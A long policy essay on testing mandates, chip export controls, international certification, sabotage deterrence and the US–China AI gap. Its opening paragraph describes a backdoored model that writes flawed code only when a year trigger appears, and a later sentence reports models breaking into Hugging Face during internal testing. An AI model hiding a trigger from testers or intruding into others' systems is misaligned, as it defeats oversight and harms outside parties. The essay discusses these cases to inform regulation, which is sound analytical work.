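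A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and other institutions trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when the prompt said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and an examiner who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. The experiment does not show that any commercial model has such a trigger, but a foreign model that had one could pass an ordinary test and still be unsafe, which is the subject of the House committees' fifth finding.

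Testing at release also comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test inside the company, so a review before public release would not have prevented it. The American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes it, applies before release or deployment, so a developer could apparently continue using an unreviewed model for its own research. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and verification organizations would assess those risks at the largest companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that leading companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do this, but foreign developers are not required to.

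The compute thresholds that decide which models fall under a mandate lose their meaning as training methods improve. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modeling had halved roughly every eight months since 2012, though the true figure could be anywhere between about five and 14 months. If this continued, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would require:

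10²⁶ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations after two years

10²⁶ ÷ 2⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations after four years

The second number is about half the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. A fixed threshold would then exempt developers whose models are as capable as those that worried Congress when it passed the law. Distillation makes the problem worse, because the FRONTIER Act counts the compute a developer uses for original training and later modifications, but not the compute someone else used to build the model whose outputs the developer copied.

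Neither bill with a 10²⁶ threshold makes this easy to correct. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could propose a new definition, but both chambers of Congress would have to approve it and it would have to become law. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. The Act directs them to consider improvements in efficiency, which would usually be a reason to lower the threshold.

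The executive order avoids the problem by selecting models according to their measured cyber abilities. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs the full review, and a foreign developer can decline to submit its model. Compute is easier to estimate from outside, at least when a developer trains on chips whose location and number are known. A law could combine the two by requiring a quick first test for models above a low compute threshold, then a full review for those that show strong abilities in dangerous areas. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can already place a model in the stricter category even if it falls below the compute threshold.

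### Slowing the leader and protecting incumbents

The main objection from people who want to beat China is that a mandate slows companies that obey American law, while most of its foreign targets can ignore it, as the four developers in the example above illustrate. The executive order says that the United States leads in AI partly because it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Gottheimer, by contrast, says that his bill is a way to "win the race the right way".

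How much of its lead a country would lose depends on what the developer may do during the review. If the developer can use the model internally and start work on the next one, a 60-day review delays each release by two months, and the delay does not accumulate. A ban on internal use would close the gap in release testing, but it would set the developer back further. Suppose that each model helps to build the next, that a generation normally takes six months, and that the developer has to wait two months before using each new model. A generation then takes eight months, and after three generations the developer is six months behind where it would have been.

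A delayed release can also slow rivals. Chinese companies that distill American models have to wait for the release, so they cannot copy a model during, say, a two-month NSA review. This benefit is smaller if they can make progress without American outputs. The review also gives software companies time to fix flaws that the new model could exploit. Because the most capable models are mostly American, testers under an American mandate will often examine a dangerous ability before it appears anywhere else.

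Some critics believe large AI companies want regulation because it keeps competitors out. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, which gave critics a reason for suspicion. A company with hundreds of lawyers can comply more easily than a start-up, and officials who depend on the industry for expertise may write rules around the methods its largest companies already use.

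Compute thresholds address much of the complaint that testing mandates burden small companies. At the speed an H100 achieves in a well-run project, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that is $140 million for a single successful run, before salaries, failed experiments and data. A company that can afford this can also afford a government test. But the protection weakens as chips become cheaper, and lowering the threshold to keep up with better methods would subject smaller companies to the mandate. Open-weight developers face particular difficulty because they may earn little from a model and cannot promise to monitor how people use it, which rules out any safety case that depends on monitoring customers.

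Developers could also capture their auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers choose and pay the organizations that examine them, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. For the annual audit, the bill forbids payments that depend on the result and bars either side from having a financial stake in the other. The government would also have to revoke the license of any verification organization that lost its independence from the AI industry. An auditor could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. Government testers don't need a developer's business, but they may want to work for the developer later, and a president can press them to approve a company he favors or reject one he dislikes.

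A mandate can also protect American companies from foreign competitors. If the United States required Chinese developers to hand their weights to an intelligence agency, OpenAI and Anthropic would face less competition at home, whether or not the excluded models were dangerous. One way to tell a safety rule from a trade barrier is to ask whether a foreign developer that meets the standard can enter the market. A government that wanted to admit such developers could accept tests from an independent laboratory in a third country, so that they wouldn't have to reveal their weights or training methods to a rival's intelligence agency. Both governments would have to trust the laboratory, and its findings would still bind only developers that wanted to sell in the country requiring the tests.

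## How other states can be brought to comply, and how they respond

A testing law in one country does not stop other governments from licensing their own developers as they like. To hold foreign developers to a standard, a leading state has to change what their governments do. It can offer chips and trade to governments that regulate AI, persuade other suppliers to join its restrictions, or threaten to sabotage projects it considers dangerous.

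### Chips in exchange for regulation

In 2023 Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and several co-authors proposed a system called jurisdictional certification. An international organization would certify countries, rather than companies or models, after checking that each country holds civilian AI to agreed safety standards and enforces its rules. Members would then ban imports of goods that contain AI, or whose supply chains use it, from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialized chips.

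Aviation already works in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration judges whether a foreign government supervises its airlines to international standards. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could no longer add flights to the United States, no matter how safe each one was. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023. The airlines wanted American passengers, so they had good reason to press their government to meet the standard.

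An import ban would be harder to enforce for AI than for flights, because customs officers know where an airplane comes from but cannot tell whether an engineer designed a car part with an uncertified model. Withholding chips is more practical. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes doing this through a "Secure Chips Agreement". An International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would monitor national rules for frontier AI, and a country without a certified system could not import advanced chips.

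The agreement would start with a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique number. Members would then record each change of owner and audit chips at random. Later they would add security features to the chips and use the agreement to reinforce the agency's inspections. Belfield considers chips easier to control than nuclear equipment because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each dual-use item that nuclear suppliers restrict has between six and 59. But he expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. The institutions would matter much less if better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, reduced the need for huge data centers.

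A country like Malaysia would have strong reasons to join. It makes no advanced AI chips, and under the November 2026 rule its companies need American licenses to import them. Certification could replace those licenses with a general permission. Malaysia would also have a say in the standards and some assurance that developers elsewhere follow them.

China would gain more chips than Malaysia would, but it would also give up more. Before the remote-access rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centers abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips (cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026). A legal supply on that scale would be very valuable to Chinese developers. In return, Beijing would have to let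 foreigners examine how it regulates its most important technology companies, some of which also work for its military.

China would also have to trust the supplier. The United States opened the way to H200 sales in January 2026 and restricted rentals ten months later. If China relied on imports and neglected its own chip industry, a future US president could cut off the supply and leave it with no alternative. Beijing already keeps approved H200s out to protect demand for domestic processors. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told The Business Times that Beijing's priority is to end dependence on the United States within two to three years. An offer of American chips is worth less to China as it nears that goal.

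The United States would probably fail a demanding certification test, since it has no federal law requiring developers to have frontier models tested. If it founded a certification system without passing the test, other governments could fairly call the standards a trade barrier. If other countries founded the system without the United States, they would have no authority over Nvidia's exports, but they could still withhold Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese manufacturing.

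### What allied governments add

Withholding chips fails if another country supplies them. The Netherlands has the lithography company ASML, Japan makes many of the other machines and chemicals that chip factories need, Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC, and South Korea makes most of the memory for AI processors. The United States already claims authority over many of these products. But its investigators cannot search a warehouse in Eindhoven or seize a company's records in Tokyo without local customs officers and prosecutors, and the local government may not want to help.

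Japan and the Netherlands took nearly a year to follow the first American controls on chipmaking equipment. The United States imposed its controls in October 2022 and reached an understanding with both countries the following January. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese factories bought what they could in the meantime and continued to buy older machines that remained legal. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 49% in the first quarter of 2024. American companies also benefited from this demand. The House Select Committee on China reported in October 2025 that China had bought $38 billion of equipment in 2024 from the five largest makers, three of which are American, up 66% from 2022.

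Allies hesitate partly because they bear costs for a policy that Washington designs. Chinese orders help fund ASML's research, and Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their memory chips at factories in China. Allies also risk Chinese retaliation. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, European carmakers began to run short within weeks, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. Although the dispute was not about AI chips, it showed how quickly China could harm an ally's industry in response to a decision about technology.

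A willing ally can also miss violations. In 2024 the research company TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip that Taiwan's TSMC had made, although TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. TSMC had apparently made the chip for another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which denied any link to Huawei. Taiwan added Huawei and China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, to its export control list in June 2025, years after the United States restricted both.

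The November 2026 rule showed that Washington can change foreign companies' behavior without waiting for its allies. Within days, TSMC and Samsung told Chinese customers that they would pause some deliveries while they applied for American licenses, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Asianet Newsable (*TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*). The rule had closed a route by which Chinese designers obtained powerful processors after an independent packaging or testing company certified that the design was outside the controls. The pause also affected smartphone chips, which American officials will probably license, but the delay could disrupt production. Foreign companies therefore obey American rules quickly, but they and their governments bear the consequences of rules they had no vote on.

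### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival that refuses certification and makes its own chips may still respond to threats. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that states trailing in a race for superintelligence have a reason to stop the leading project before it succeeds. If the project loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, its government may be able to dominate all the others.

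Suppose American intelligence learns that a Chinese project is about to use AI to speed up AI research dramatically. The United States could warn Beijing, then covertly corrupt the training run so that the model performs badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the data center's computers or, as a last resort, bomb the building. China could do the same to an American project. If both governments expect this, neither should bid for dominance, because the attempt would probably end in sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists, because large data centers are fairly easy to disrupt.

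"Superintelligence Strategy" does not recommend that the United States seek a monopoly on superintelligence, because an American bid would invite the same sabotage as a Chinese one. The paper predicts that great powers will keep competing in chip manufacturing, the economy and military technology, and it aims its controls on chips and model weights at terrorist groups and small pariah states.

Whether the threat works depends on how much a state expects to gain. Let *G* be the value of a successful bid, *L* the loss if rivals sabotage it, and *p* the probability that they detect and stop it in time. The bid is not worthwhile if the expected loss exceeds the expected gain:

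*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, which means *p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If a state would gain as much from a successful AI project as it would lose from a sabotaged one, a 50% chance of sabotage makes the expected gain and loss equal. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance must exceed 90% for the expected loss to be larger. A wrecked data center might cost tens of billions of dollars, but lasting military dominance would be worth far more to a government that wanted it. Rivals could then deter the project only if they were almost certain to detect and stop it.

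Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the nuclear comparison soon after the paper appeared. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a government has to strike first, based on intelligence about a training run that may look like any other. It is also unclear what should trigger the strike. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that a threat can deter even if it isn't certain to succeed, and that governments could agree to treat fully automated AI research as the red line. But automation is gradual. Scher observes that companies are already trying to automate their researchers' work while humans remain important to it, so two governments could easily disagree about when a project had crossed the line.

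Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly. A developer can keep copies of its weights and code at several sites and use them to restart. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its nuclear weapons work into a larger secret program that inspectors failed to uncover before the 1991 Gulf War. Supporters can answer that repeated sabotage would still deny a project the uninterrupted months it needs, as long as the saboteurs keep finding the project.

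The most serious objection is the risk of escalation between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell one another in advance how they would respond to a destabilizing project, allow some transparency into data centers and build them far from cities. An attack on a remote data center would kill fewer civilians, but such a center is also easier to attack, and a government that feared sabotage might bury or hide its chips instead. They also mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. American leaders preferred living with a nuclear-armed China to attacking it, and Beijing might expect them to make the same choice about AI.

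### What inspectors would have to check

Certification and agreed red lines both require a way to find out what another country's developers are doing. Inspection is easiest at a data center that the government has declared. Inspectors would count the chips, compare them with a registry, and check that nobody was using them for an unreported training run.

One proposal, which Belfield describes, is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with an unreported job may fail to answer in time, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work. If a developer secretly used 5% of its chips and the test always caught a busy one, checking 60 would find at least one with a probability of:

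1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

But the auditor can only challenge chips it knows about. It also has to know what each chip should be doing, because modern training includes long periods in which a model generates answers, much as it does when serving customers.

Large hidden projects use enough electricity to leave traces. A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s at the speed assumed earlier for a well-run project. These chips would draw well over 30 megawatts, roughly as much as 25,000 American homes. Satellites and electricity records could help find such a site, although a government might disguise it as an ordinary data center. Small research clusters draw too little power to leave such traces.

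Scher lists 28 measures for verifying an international halt on frontier AI research, many of which would also help with narrower agreements. Some would use intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. These offers would be most useful where inspectors have the least access, but an engineer who reported a Chinese state project would take a far greater risk than someone who reports financial crimes in the US.

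Inspectors could also work permanently inside the leading companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But at an AI company, an inspector from a rival country might learn the methods that the company most wants to protect. Scher suggests that an AI system could read the company's code and report only violations. The inspectors would need proof that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it, and such tools are not ready.

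Chips that enforce limits themselves would reduce the need for trust. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes several designs. With offline licensing, a chip would stop working after a set amount of use unless its owner installed a new license. Another design would let a chip exchange data quickly only with a fixed group of other chips, so its owner could not link thousands of them for a large training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that not all of the measures that change hardware are ready for use. The millions of chips already in data centers would not have these features, and a country that designed its own chips could leave them out.

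Some legal powers have never been tested. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever demanded such an inspection. Governments may worry that it would find nothing, or that the other side would demand one in return.

### The nuclear and Cold War precedents

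Supporters of certification usually cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, as a model. The American chip controls are more like the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its allies used from 1949 to 1994 to keep military and industrial technology from communist countries.

| | Nuclear nonproliferation system | CoCom |
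|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | Nuclear material and the equipment to produce it | Weapons, nuclear goods and a long list of industrial products, including computers |
| Who accepted limits | Nearly every country, though five could keep their weapons | Sellers in 17 countries; the targets had no say |
| What members received | Help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament | American technology, protection and, at first, economic aid |
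| How members checked compliance | IAEA inspections | National licensing and customs, with no inspectors |
| Result | Nine nuclear-armed states today | Soviet computing stayed years behind, partly for other reasons |

The NPT has done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The treaty is only part of the reason this did not happen. Most countries never tried to build a bomb, and American pressure stopped some that did. South Korea and Taiwan both had secret weapons programs in the 1970s and gave them up when the United States threatened to withdraw support. Unlike China, both depended on American protection.

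The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to stop governments that wanted the bomb badly enough to accept the consequences. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq joined but hid its program from inspectors. North Korea left in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. The treaty also never required the strongest countries to give up their nuclear weapons immediately, whereas a certification system for AI would have to bind the United States and China to be of much use.

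CoCom had no treaty, and every member could veto an exception. It worked best while its members feared the Soviet Union and relied on American aid. In the early 1950s it applied stricter limits to China than to the Soviet Union, but Britain wanted the trade and abandoned the extra restrictions in 1957. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology to build a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honor their contracts, and he withdrew the measure within five months. That dispute is the nearest precedent for today's American rules on foreign sellers, which TSMC and ASML have so far obeyed, largely because they depend far more on American technology than the pipeline companies did.

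Violations could also go unnoticed for years. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard in the early 1980s, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the controls. The Soviet navy could use the machines to make quieter submarine propellers. The sale became public only in 1987.

It is hard to say how far CoCom delayed the Soviet Union. American estimates in the 1980s often put Soviet computing five to ten years behind, but central planning also held the industry back, as did a decision in the late 1960s to copy IBM's computers, which left Soviet engineers following old American designs. The controls were also expensive. A panel of the US National Academies estimated in 1987 that American national security controls had cost the economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in a single year.

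### China's use of minerals

The Soviet Union could do little to punish CoCom's members for their export controls, but China supplies minerals that American factories and weapons makers need. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US government figures in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

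In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it restricted exports of seven rare-earth elements. That October it claimed authority over certain foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of the value. It borrowed this method from American export law but set a far lower threshold.

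Presidents Trump and Xi reached a truce in Busan at the end of October 2025. China suspended the minerals ban and its newest rare-earth rules, and the United States suspended its restrictions on companies owned by listed firms. Chinese pressure had weakened an American export control within weeks. The two governments then reached what The Business Times calls a tacit understanding that China would keep minerals flowing and the United States would not impose new technology restrictions. American officials complained that Chinese rare-earth magnets still arrived too slowly.

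The remote-access rule of November 2026 put this understanding at risk. The next day, the Chinese Foreign Ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction" (the use of American law against people in other countries), according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted.

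Beijing could easily have retaliated by letting its suspension of the minerals ban expire, but on November 24 it extended the suspension until January 27, 2027. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that other controls remained in force, including general licensing requirements and a ban on sales for American military use. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero suggests that Beijing held back because Chinese officials believe the latest restrictions come from a faction within the administration, and they want to preserve their relationship with the president. China also gave up little by waiting two months, because the wider trade truce expires on January 10 and it can let the ban return soon afterward.

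Restricting mineral exports in retaliation has the same weakness as chip controls, because it gives customers a reason to find other suppliers. On the day of China's protest, Trump met the leaders of India, Australia and Japan in Manila and promoted deals to reduce reliance on "any single foreign supplier", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. New mines and refineries take years to build, so China will keep much of this power in the near future.

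### China's own controls on AI

China is also preparing to withhold its own technology. In July 2026 Chinese authorities talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) about limiting foreign access to top Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) links these talks partly to concern about American models such as Mythos.

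A formal draft followed on October 16. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of restricted exports, including the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists the thresholds as 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters or a place among the world's top 10 models on relevant rankings. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the parameter and ranking thresholds apply to models trained on "important data", a broad Chinese legal category for information that could harm national security or public order if leaked. The draft would also restrict designs for advanced AI chips.

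The draft would still let foreigners use Chinese models through an app or website. Installing a covered model in a data center abroad would count as an export, but a Chinese company could receive an automatic license if it owned the equipment. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source projects would get simpler procedures. The effect on future open-weight releases depends on how officials run those procedures. The public could comment on the draft until November 15.

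The Commerce Ministry justified the draft partly on safety grounds, citing the danger that someone might use the models to attack critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control. American officials give similar reasons for their own restrictions. Both countries could therefore withhold their best models from each other for safety reasons without agreeing on what makes a model safe.

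Their domestic tests differ considerably. A 2024 technical standard sets out how Chinese companies should carry out the security assessments that have been mandatory for many public AI services since August 2023. A company prepares at least 2,000 test questions and samples the model's answers, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them. The standard's risk categories cover political content, discrimination, commercial violations and the infringement of personal rights. Models used only for research are exempt.

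These categories leave out help with cyberattacks on infrastructure, although newer guidance from Chinese government advisers discusses such dangers. An American developer's model could pass every cyber test and still fail the Chinese assessment because of an answer about Taiwan. Under a certification system, both countries could test for a short list of shared dangers and leave everything else to national law.

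### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration has rejected the kind of international body that certification would require. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international organizations to assert centralized control over AI. Two months earlier, China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The administration has been more willing to deal with Beijing directly.

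Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and begin regular talks on AI. The channel might matter if one country's AI agent accidentally entered the other's infrastructure. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The investor Stephen Wu adds that much depends on who answers the calls and what counts as an incident. A stolen model, for example, might or might not qualify.

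Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods fits that position because it would not oblige either country to test anything. It could still help if it led Chinese regulators to look for cyber and biological dangers that their current tests neglect.

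The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the United States announced the remote-access rule. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC both presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent described a spoken understanding and did not mention inspections, and he said the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

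Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had warned before the meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, a few weeks before the trade truce was due to expire.

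## How much time restrictions buy

A binding treaty on AI looks unlikely for now, so supporters of chip controls defend them mainly as a way to gain time. Let *R*₁ be the date when a Chinese developer reaches some capability under the controls, and *R*₀ the date when it would have reached it without them. The delay from the controls is *R*₁ − *R*₀. Researchers can't observe *R*₀, only the lead, *R*₁ − *L*, where *L* is the date when an American developer reached the same capability.

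A seven-month lead over Chinese developers does not show how much the controls have delayed them. If they would have trailed by seven months anyway, because they started later and had less money, the controls have had no effect. If they would have drawn level, the controls have delayed them by seven months, and if they would have been five months ahead, by a year. A shrinking lead does not prove that the controls have failed either, since it might have shrunk faster without them.

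The ideal test would compare the same Chinese companies with and without free access to chips. Comparing the years before and after the first controls in October 2022 is a poor substitute, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later and every large developer changed its plans. Another option is to look at companies that face no controls. The French developer Mistral can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford, but its models have also trailed the American leaders, so a shortage of imported chips cannot be the only reason developers fall behind. The remaining method is to estimate how much computing power China would have had without the controls and convert the difference into months of delay.

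### Current measures of the lead

The research organization Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it used the index to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the scoring. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months.

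Most of the best open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese, but Meta, an American company, published many of the strongest ones in 2023 and 2024. Comparing the two countries directly, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, found a longer lag. On May 1, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. It borrowed a method from school testing, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

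p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI chose the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On its ability scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260, and DeepSeek's model scored 800. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

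Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking skills. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, using a 32-step attack that it thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model may stall from poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

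Moonshot's Kimi K3, released the same month, did better than GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leaders. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in about half the cases. The assessment does not convert these results into months, but Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that they put K3 about six months behind. By October 16, after Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks.

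President Trump has claimed a much longer lead. After his September 2026 summit with Xi, he said the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people put the lead at two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He did not say how anyone had measured the lead. He was explaining why he did not want to share American technology, and a large lead strengthened his argument.

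### Why the measures differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as American models from two months earlier, while CAISI's suite, which includes private tests, put it eight months behind. On one mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, a difference too small to separate them clearly. On CAISI's private test of translating programs into other computer languages, the scores were 44% and 78%. A developer can train its model to do well on a public test, sometimes without meaning to. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, though some private tests may exaggerate it because they rely on outside hosting companies that do not always run open models well.

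A small difference in scores can also represent many months of development. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind US models in performance, the smallest gap on record. In Epoch AI's May data, the average gap was eight points, about 5% of GPT-5.5's score. But OpenAI took more than eight months to gain the same eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

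Comparing release dates can also understate the American lead, because American companies sometimes use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and never release some at all. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch AI's estimate of seven for this reason. Even with this generous correction, the total of about nine months is still below Trump's lower figure.

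All of these measures show how long ago the leader had the ability that the rival has now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, the time the rival will need to reach the leader's present level. The two can differ considerably. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A government that wants to know how long it has to prepare needs a forecast of the forward-looking gap.

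### How much computing power China has

Estimates of computing power all show a large American advantage, but they count different things. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share of global high-end capacity at about 74%. Chung, in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, writes that the United States owns roughly ten times as many advanced AI chips as China. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compared the computing power that leading American and Chinese developers can use, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk reports that IFP found an American advantage of about 16 to 1.

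China's total computing power is uncertain because some of its chips are smuggled and others are in foreign data centers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts purchases, smuggling, domestic production and rentals, and estimates the total at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Even the low figure is nearly 900 times the 2,048 weaker chips that DeepSeek reported using for V3. China therefore has plenty of computing power for a few very large training runs, but that power is divided among many companies, which also need it to serve customers.

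China's domestic chip production supplies much less than imports do. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites IFP estimates that in 2026 American companies would produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million B300s, one of Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1% to 2% as much. Huawei's latest chip is weaker than Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Feith adds that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

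Memory is also a bottleneck. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript, only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei made in 2026 used Chinese memory. The rest relied on stockpiled or smuggled memory, or on slower substitutes. The transcript forecasts that American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. It also reports a gap in the rules that let Chinese companies buy more than a million Nvidia graphics cards just below the export limits in 2026 and use them for AI.

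King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated in May that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising China's computing power by more than 60%. Rented chips would then make up at least three-eighths of China's total (0.6 ÷ 1.6), a little above IFP's forecast of nearly a third by the end of 2027. Whether their share is still that large by then depends on how the Commerce Department applies its November rule on remote access.

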